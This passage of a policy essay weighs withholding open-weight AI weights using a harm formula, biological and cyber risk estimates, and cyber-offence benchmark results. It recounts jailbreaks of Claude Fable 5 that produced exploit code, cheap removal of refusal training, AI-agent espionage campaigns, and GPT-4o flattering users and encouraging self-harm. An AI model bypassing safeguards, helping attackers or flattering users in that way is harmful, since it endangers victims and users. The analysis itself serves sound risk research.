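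An exchange under *marginal risk is bs* shows why the choice of comparison matters. A reader imagined several companies, each with an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first system built would have a 10% chance of being safe, and a safe system would stop the other companies. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two companies and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points to a risk that is already unacceptable. The post had suggested that one developer's share should be roughly the total risk divided by the number of developers, which its author conceded was too simple. In this example, stopping one of the three companies would barely reduce the risk, but a rule that stopped all three would eliminate it.

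The accumulation objection therefore applies differently to a developer and to a government. A developer deciding about one model can reasonably ask what that model adds, but a government writing a rule should ask what all the releases it covers would add over the years it is in force. In the invented example, the government should count 63%, not 5%. Its baseline should be the weights already public when the rule takes effect, because the rule can't recall them. Using 2023 as the baseline would credit the rule with preventing harm that it came too late to prevent.

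The objection also does not show that the total harm is large. A 63% increase in a rare and minor crime adds little harm, so evidence about the size of the harm is still needed. Such evidence is scarce because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the effect of a release on later harm is complex to estimate and depends on context.

### A formula for the five premises

The premises can be written as a rough calculation of what a restriction is worth each year:

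net value = H × m × e − C

- H is the yearly harm that people or models would cause with open weights of the kind the rule covers.
- m is the share of that harm that would not happen otherwise, given closed models, weights already public and other tools.
- e is the share of that addition that the rule would prevent.
- C is the yearly cost of the restriction, including the benefits of open weights that people would lose.

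H is an expected value that combines ability and intent, so a disaster that would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year counts as $10 billion. The restriction is worth having if its net value is above zero.

The quantities m and e are easy to confuse. Finding m means comparing a world where developers publish such weights with one where nobody does, while finding e means estimating how far an actual rule would move the first world towards the second. If foreign developers ignored an American rule and published equivalent models, m could be high while e was close to zero.

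Because the formula multiplies its terms, strong evidence for one term cannot make up for a near-zero value in another. A frightening demonstration of what a model can do raises H but does not show whether withholding the weights would help. A very large H can still justify a restriction when m and e are modest, which is how the biological argument worked.

### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

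In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He compared this with a world where nobody published such weights and closed models had good safeguards. His figure is therefore already H × m, and multiplying it by m again would apply the same discount twice.

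Most of the estimate comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people by Greenblatt's figure, and he thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some allowance for worse pandemics and copycat attacks, both of which he discusses. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

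One reader questioned whether there were enough potential bioterrorists to pose much risk. The security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage cheaply, and the reader noted that terrorists do not seem to use such ideas. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk, but he thought it hard to rule out a few slightly competent attempts, which are all his low probability estimates require.

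Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which makes the harm $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He supposed that withholding would remove most of the risk, so e is close to 1 and the whole sum counts in favour of a restriction. To outweigh it, open weights would have to raise GDP by 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models in closed form, which he doubted. These figures imply a GDP of about $100 trillion, roughly that of the whole world. He still thought publication probably did more good than harm at that level of ability, because he expected open weights to reduce the risk of loss of control.

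The small-uplift assumption does not specify a number, but one hundredth of Greenblatt's estimate can illustrate it. Expected deaths would then be 1,000 a year, and the annual harm would be $1 billion to $10 billion, or 0.001% to 0.01% of the same GDP. A restriction could cost tens of billions of dollars a year and still be worthwhile under Greenblatt's original estimate, but with the smaller figure, a cost of $10 billion a year would cancel even the highest estimate of the benefit. If the restriction prevented only 30% of the harm, the benefit would be $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year.

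### An invented cyber case

The figures in this example are invented and do not estimate anything. Suppose that attackers using open-weight models cause $50 billion of damage a year, so H = $50 billion. Most of these attackers would manage with closed models, older weights or ordinary hacking tools, and only a fifth of the damage depends on the newer weights, so m = 0.2. A rule stops some releases, but foreign developers and leaked copies limit its effect, so e = 0.3. The rule then prevents:

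$50 billion × 0.2 × 0.3 = $3 billion a year

The $3 billion benefit is before costs. If the restriction costs $1 billion a year, the net benefit is $2 billion, and if it costs $5 billion, there is a net loss of $2 billion. Only 6% of the original $50 billion counts in favour of the rule, so a headline figure for AI-assisted cybercrime is little help in judging the case for withholding. The benefit also depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be $7.5 billion if m were 0.5, and $1 billion if e were 0.1.

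Nobody has measured m or e for cyberattacks well enough to give them real values. The formula is still useful because it separates disagreements that people often run together. For example, two people may agree that AI makes cybercrime much worse but disagree about whether a rule would keep the weights from criminals. For nonconsensual sexual imagery, money measures little of the injury to a victim, so H can be the number of victims instead, though weighing it against C then takes a moral judgement. The formula also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of, a limit that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

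### Why the verdict can change

Every term in the formula can change after a government adopts a rule. H rises as models improve and falls as defences improve. The value of m can fall if criminals get easier access to closed models, and e falls when a developer the rule doesn't cover publishes equivalent weights. C grows as more companies and researchers come to depend on open models. A restriction that was a mistake in 2024 could therefore be right in 2026, and a good rule can later become useless.

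NTIA advised watching open weights and restricting them only if the risks grew. One of the monitoring tasks listed in the Benton Institute's summary of that advice, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, is measuring how long open models take to match abilities that first appear in closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the risk from automated vulnerability searches was also provisional. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. If either assumption fails, the estimate has to be redone.

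The evidence can also change while the facts stay the same. In another invented example, a rule costs $5 billion a year and has a one in ten chance of preventing $70 billion of damage a year. Otherwise it prevents nothing. The expected benefit is $7 billion a year, so the rule is justified when the government adopts it. If a year of testing then shows that the danger was never real, the rule is wasting $5 billion a year and the government should repeal it, although adopting it was reasonable. Had the chance been one in twenty, the expected benefit would have been $3.5 billion and the rule unjustified, even if the attacks later happened. A past restriction should be judged by the evidence that people had or could have gathered at the time.

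The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may impose ineffective or unnecessary rules, and governments that wait may allow serious harm. With open weights, waiting is the harder mistake to undo, because a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot withdraw published ones. A rule adopted after the damage appears therefore covers only newer models. This is a reason to accept a temporary restriction on somewhat weaker evidence than a permanent one would need, provided that it expires or gets a real review. The advantage of withholding weights lasts only until another developer publishes equally capable ones.

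## Removable safeguards

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the people its safeguards are meant to stop can remove those safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. This is a reason to withhold weights whatever the type of misuse, but its strength depends on what the model can do without safeguards.

### What the developer loses

Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Others are separate programs that check what users send and what the model answers. A developer can publish these filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can simply switch them off. Nor does refusal training last, because anyone with the weights can undo it cheaply, as *A Multi-Tiered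 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments. Thousands of versions without safeguards are already public, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes weakens its refusals, so honest users can lose safeguards by accident. They can also restore protection, and a company such as a bank has good reason to do so. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies running open-weight models to add their own filters, access limits and human oversight. A fraudster has no reason to follow that advice, so the loss of safeguards matters most when the user intends harm.

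The developer also loses the ability to see how people use the model. Tse and colleagues note that the developer cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Researchers therefore struggle to find out how far open-weight models have spread and what people use them for, which makes the debate harder to settle.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. Casper and colleagues say users were downloading that model more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each user would decide whether to switch. UK AISI,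 the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of all these options as permanent.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute over a closed model in June 2026 shows what the power to withdraw a model involves. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got around those safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

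Amazon took its findings to the Trump administration on the evening of June 11. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). When they failed, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order. A US official confirmed to reporters that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The order used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from both models. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it cut off everyone.

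The two sides disagreed about whether the danger was real. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the administration feared that hostile groups could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards with unusual prompts. David Sacks said that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or remove the model, IBTimes UK reported in *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. On the day of the order, before Sacks's remarks, Anthropic had said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that the vulnerabilities the company had seen were minor and already known. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions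 defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed out of line with the findings.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The suspension of Fable 5 worked as a recall, though it may well have been unnecessary, and it cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Users lost access within five hours of the letter, and Anthropic had a repair in place 18 days later. Anthropic also tested whether other models could reproduce Amazon's results, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could. A similar letter to Moonshot could not have recalled the weights people had already downloaded. The suspension therefore took little away from attackers, who could have used Kimi K2.7 instead.

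### A multiplier of other harms

The argument from removable safeguards applies to every kind of misuse, because developers use the same refusals, filters and account bans to guard against malicious code, fraudulent messages and sexual images of real people. The argument therefore still holds if biological uplift is assumed to be small, and it does not depend on which of the remaining harms proves worst.

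However, a safeguard is worth only the harm it prevents. Let D be the yearly harm that people would do with a model that had no safeguards, and s the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent if the developer kept the weights. Publishing the weights then adds at most D × s, and less if people would otherwise do some of the same harm with other tools. In an invented example where D is $200 million and s is 0.8, publication adds at most $160 million a year. If the safeguards were poor and s was 0.1, it would add at most $20 million. For a harmless model D is zero, so removing even good safeguards adds no harm.

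Harm from removable safeguards should be counted under the type of misuse involved, such as cyberattacks or fraud. If a criminal removes a model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the damage already belongs in the total for cyberattacks. Listing it again under removable safeguards would count it twice.

At its release, gpt-oss-120b was a capable general model but weak at hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that it never refused a request in OpenAI's cyber tests and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Removing its safeguards would therefore have done little to help users carry out cyberattacks.

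Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was a much stronger coding model. In August 2026 the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Here D is large, so any harm that safeguards would have prevented is a loss. Ding and Anderson reported that Z.AI also alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights. Those warnings stay useful even after someone removes the strengthened safeguards.

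A specialised image model can do great harm with very little general ability. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. Such a model may run on a laptop and probably falls far below the computing thresholds in recent laws. Users have also added abilities that some of these models lacked at release, so stronger refusals would have solved only part of the problem.

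### Closed models can misbehave too

One objection is that users can also get harmful help from closed models. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Researchers have also removed a closed model's protections through its customer fine-tuning service. If attackers can easily bypass closed models' protections, s is small and withholding weights achieves little.

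The usual reply is that the developer of a closed model can notice the misuse, ban the account and fix the weakness. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, a policy that it says hurts it with customers. The reply is strongest for misuse that takes time, because an attacker who needs a model for weeks gives the developer many chances to step in. It is weaker when a single answer is enough to cause the harm, since the developer can then prevent only the next case. The developer also has to find out about the misuse. Amazon reported its technique, but a criminal would not have done so. Some closed developers may also monitor their customers badly, so open models should be compared with closed models as companies actually run them.

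Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need, and how easily others can find them. An open-weight model stripped of its safeguards would score high on the last three, because it refuses almost nothing, needs no clever prompting and can be downloaded. The first criterion, marginal risk, remains to be assessed.

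### Filtering the training data

Developers who want to publish weights can try to ensure that removing the safeguards unlocks little, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues find that this can work when the developer removes a whole field of science. One such filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering works poorly against simpler tendencies, such as producing abusive text, and against narrow scientific topics.

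The effect of filtering training data depends on how it is done. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data was not cut in the same way.

Filtering training data works poorly for cyber skills because they overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Someone who repairs a security flaw has to find it and understand what an attacker could do with it. A developer can remove malware and hacking guides from the data, but a model still learns from ordinary software how to read code, spot errors and use a computer's command line. Removing ordinary software too would leave the model of little use to programmers, who are among its main users.

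OpenAI's tests support this explanation. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training on hacking challenges and saw little improvement. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. If these weaknesses were holding the model back, improvements in general ability will make later models better at hacking even when developers filter hacking material out of the training data.

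The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developer excluded from its training data collections of exploits, malware source code and material on how attackers work. After testing how well the model could find vulnerabilities without human help, the developer still judged its offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded". Only a comparison with the same model trained on unfiltered data would show how much offensive ability the filter removed. Filtering looks even less promising against fraud, since a scam may need only fluent, persuasive writing.

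### Tamper resistance and modular training

Another approach is to train the model to resist later changes. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes laborious. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss these methods, but note critics' complaints that the methods weaken useful abilities or are easy to get around. Testing them is also difficult. A small experiment in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that a model can show no trace of an ability at release and still let someone restore it. Even a safeguard that is hard to remove protects less than the effort of removing it suggests, because once one attacker shares an altered copy, others can download it.

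Modular training is meant to keep dangerous knowledge separate from the start, and Amodei named it as a promising way to make open weights safer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a model with a removable compartment for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, for example, the virology compartment always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from only part of it, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the compartment. A developer could delete the compartment before publishing the weights and keep it in the version for trusted customers.

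In the most realistic test, the researchers trained 800-million-parameter models with compartments for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a compartment removed knowledge of its subject about as well as never training on it, and general ability hardly suffered. The researchers then imitated an attacker by training the model on a small sample of the missing material. The model resisted relearning it about as well as a model trained on filtered data. By contrast, further training mostly reversed an "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

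Compartments did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject, a situation closer to what a developer faces with text from the whole internet. On a scale where 1 is the subject knowledge of a model trained on everything, models scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with compartments and 0.85 with filtering. This is probably because a compartment that specialises in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about that subject.

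These results come from models much smaller than frontier models. The largest had 5 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese open-weight models have more than 2 trillion, at least 400 times as many. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic calls the findings preliminary and says it has not used the method in any of its production models. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of a removed ability, even from a model trained on filtered data.

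The cybersecurity test gives little evidence about hacking ability. The researchers trained its compartment on security research papers and the rest of the model on ordinary code. They measured how well the model predicted text on the subject, but did not test it on actual attacks. Deleting the compartment may therefore remove knowledge of the research while leaving much of the practical skill. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap this closely.

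### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI did not rely on gpt-oss's safeguards when it decided whether to publish the model. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained private copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

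For cybersecurity, OpenAI's researchers trained copies of gpt-oss on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology they also compared them with those of other open-weight models, to see whether publishing the weights would add to what was already available. No copy reached the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy, which covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. An internal safety group reviewed the work, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and OpenAI published the weights.

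Testing a modified copy is the right standard for open weights, but it can still underestimate a model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data, simple tools and no examples of real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. Someone may also find a better way to draw out a model's abilities a year after the test, and it would work on weights that the developer can no longer withdraw. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of open-weight models set their warning levels lower than developers of closed models do.

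Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules, without outside oversight, and compared it with rivals that keep improving. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem and warn that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

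Worst-case testing helps a developer decide when withholding a model's weights is justified, but it does not replace withholding them. A developer whose model fails must still remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. Offering the model through the developer's own service first also helps with this decision, because the developer can notice unexpected misuse while it can still change its release plans.

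### Reduced cyber abilities in Chinese models

In November 2026 two leading Chinese developers tried to publish weights without the most dangerous cyber skills. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model but withheld the weights. All three acted after the Chinese government proposed its export ban on AI attack tools.

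The reduction does not seem to have weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability much, since it was still the highest-scoring open-weight model in early December. Moonshot may have removed hacking skills without harming other abilities, or it may have removed only a little. Ding and Anderson do not specify how either company made its reduction. If the developers left attack material out of the training data, the reduction should be harder to reverse than if they suppressed the skills afterwards. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving the material out is a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

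Nobody appears to have published an independent test of whether these reductions last. A useful test would follow OpenAI's approach and give a skilled team the published weights and a realistic budget, then compare the result with the model before the reduction.

Older weights also limit what the reductions in cyber skills can achieve. Tencent published a preview of Hy4 on August 28, according to Caixin's *Tencent Unveils Larger AI Model in Bid to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026), and it is unclear whether that version had the same limits. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in the summer, also remains available. Attackers can keep using these models, so weaker cyber skills in new releases will matter only if the new models would otherwise have been much more useful to attackers than the old ones.

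## Cyber offence: what open-weight models can do and how attackers use them

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and how much harm this allows in cyberattacks depends on the model's offensive cyber capability, its ability to break into computer systems without permission or damage them. An attack from scratch has three stages. First, the attacker finds a flaw in a piece of software, called a vulnerability. Then they write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner did not intend. Finally, they move from the first machine they break into through the network until they reach something valuable, such as a mail server or a customer database.

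Many attackers skip the early stages of an attack by logging in with a stolen password or using a known flaw that the victim has not yet fixed. A model can therefore help with real attacks without finding anything new. Besides the highest test scores, it matters whether a cheap model with weak safeguards can do routine hacking quickly.

### What the tests measure

Evaluators test the stages in different ways. The "narrow cyber tasks" of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each test one skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what an unfamiliar program does. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known vulnerability and records how far the model gets towards a working exploit. It does not test whether the model could have found the vulnerability. A cyber range is a simulated network with weaknesses that experts have usually arranged into a chain. The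 model starts with access to the network and must work through the chain by itself.

Success on a range does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company, because most of AISI's ranges have had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because the model works alone, whereas a human attacker could step in when it got stuck.

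### The gap in July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It covered Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which AISI had picked as candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time of their release. For each, the researchers looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between release dates.

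Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the rest fell in between. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap with closed models had been six to ten months.

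The gap was longer on simulated networks. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro was further behind on networks.

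AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The results also do not show why a model stops. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and it may have lacked a hacking skill or been unable to sustain a long plan. The researchers did not tune the open-weight models for best performance, so they think they slightly underestimated what those models can do.

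The open-weight models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full-length run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for their own online services. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines pays for hardware and electricity instead. Still, an attacker who accepts a weaker model can try many more targets for the same money.

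Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the researchers easily got past the refusals.

### Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment from the same month, found a much wider gap. It came out on July 23, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to AISI. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, but both were far behind the strongest American models. The exploit scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives more precise figures.

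| Measure | Strongest American closed models (average) | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Vulnerabilities turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

All 41 vulnerabilities are in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Full control means the exploit lets an attacker run any program on the target, the most serious outcome the test records.

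Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack a small company with weak defences once someone tells it to and gives it access to the network.

### Why the two results differ

The two July results are compatible because AISI's comparison measures how many months earlier a closed model had performed as well, while the Kimi K3 assessment measures the performance gap with the best closed models at the time of the test. GLM-5.2, which appears in both, was four months behind on the narrow tasks, but its exploit score was less than a third of the strongest American models' average.

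Closed models had improved unusually fast during those four months. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend in April. Comparing GLM-5.2 with models from February leaves out this jump. If a lag of four to seven months had continued, an open-weight model would have matched the April models between August and November. The fact that Kimi K3 did not match them in July is therefore not evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

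The choice of test probably also widened the gap. Writing an exploit for a modern browser is difficult, while some of AISI's narrow tasks suit someone with a data analyst's skills. UK AISI and CAISI note that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. If Moonshot trained the model mostly on answers from Anthropic's models, it would have learned little about advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that American security agencies accuse Moonshot of using American models to improve Kimi's programming and mathematics. But they make a similar accusation against Z.AI, whose GLM-5.2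 stayed fairly close to the closed models on the narrow tasks. The explanation remains a guess because it depends on what was in Kimi K3's training data.

The gap also overstates how much better closed models are for an ordinary attacker. The researchers switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those filters on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. An attacker who cannot get past a closed model's filters may therefore get more help from Kimi K3, although it is much weaker.

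### Tests since September

Closed models have since far surpassed the July results. In December 2026 AISI published a test on Zero Energy, a simulated research company with modern protections and no planted route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had the best score on The Last Ones in AISI's July results, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

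The Zero Energy test favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the test setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of an open-weight model released since September, so it is unclear whether the lag of four to seven months still holds. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April. Test results for the newest open-weight models would also be hard to interpret, because a low score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, might only reflect Moonshot's decision to reduce its cyber abilities.

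### What "used DeepSeek" can mean

Recent reports of attacks with open-weight models mention DeepSeek more than any other developer, but they rarely show whether the attackers needed its open weights. DeepSeek publishes weights and also runs an online service, so an attacker who "used DeepSeek" may have used that service, run the weights on their own machines, or paid another company that hosts them. Withholding the weights would not have stopped the attackers who used DeepSeek's own service, and DeepSeek could have banned their accounts. Attacks that used downloaded weights or another company's hosted copy do depend on open weights, though a hosting company can still cut off a customer.

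Many of the attacks since August involve ARTEX, a publicly available program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an attack among several AI agents. According to iTnews, its documentation suggests that it can connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models or to any service that uses OpenAI's interface. Finding ARTEX on an attacker's computer therefore does not show that the attacker used an open-weight model.

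### Vapor Panda

In October 2026 a Chinese espionage group, which the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* lists foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecom providers among the targets. A human operator set the goals and gave instructions at decision points, while the model chose which commands to run.

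Estimates of how many attacks succeeded depend on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike's own report confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, which is therefore a minimum. The company also told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 targets, roughly 70% of the total, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). This larger figure is an estimate that includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

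In at least one government intrusion, the attackers used information that had leaked in 2022 and 2024 to read mailboxes at a Greek state body and enter its internal network. CrowdStrike did not name the body, but Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects the case with a breach at the Greek foreign ministry. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority attributed that breach to a known Chinese group.

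Vapor Panda gained mainly speed and scale from AI. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the number could exceed 1,500. The group was already skilled and used familiar methods, so its case is better evidence that AI lets a capable team attack more targets at once than that AI turns beginners into experts.

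The group mostly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Published accounts do not establish whether the attackers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says only that they may have saved money by running models on their own systems.

Cost alone would have been a weak reason to run a private copy. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, 14 times the limit in AISI's network tests. At the rate AISI calculated for V4-Pro, that would cost about $17, compared with about $1,200 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The comparison is rough, because prices differ between DeepSeek's models and between input and output tokens, but it suggests that DeepSeek's online service was cheap enough for the campaign. An attacker might still prefer a private copy to hide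 their activity from the developer.

### Other attacks with open-weight models

Other state-backed groups and criminals have used ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft named Chinese and North Korean groups among them in November, though Microsoft's findings on ARTEX do not show which models each group ran. The FBI's alert of November 13 links the program to the theft of personal information about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also cites a breach of ConnectWise's cloud backup service that gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. iTnews reports that CrowdStrike thought one person based in China was probably behind the South Korean thefts.

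The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX installations, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes the FBI's explanation that these models are capable and relatively cheap, and lack "observable guardrails" when attackers describe their work as security testing. None of these advantages depends on having the weights. The alert describes ARTEX as connecting to outside providers, which suggests that online services were common, but it does not say how many attackers ran the weights themselves.

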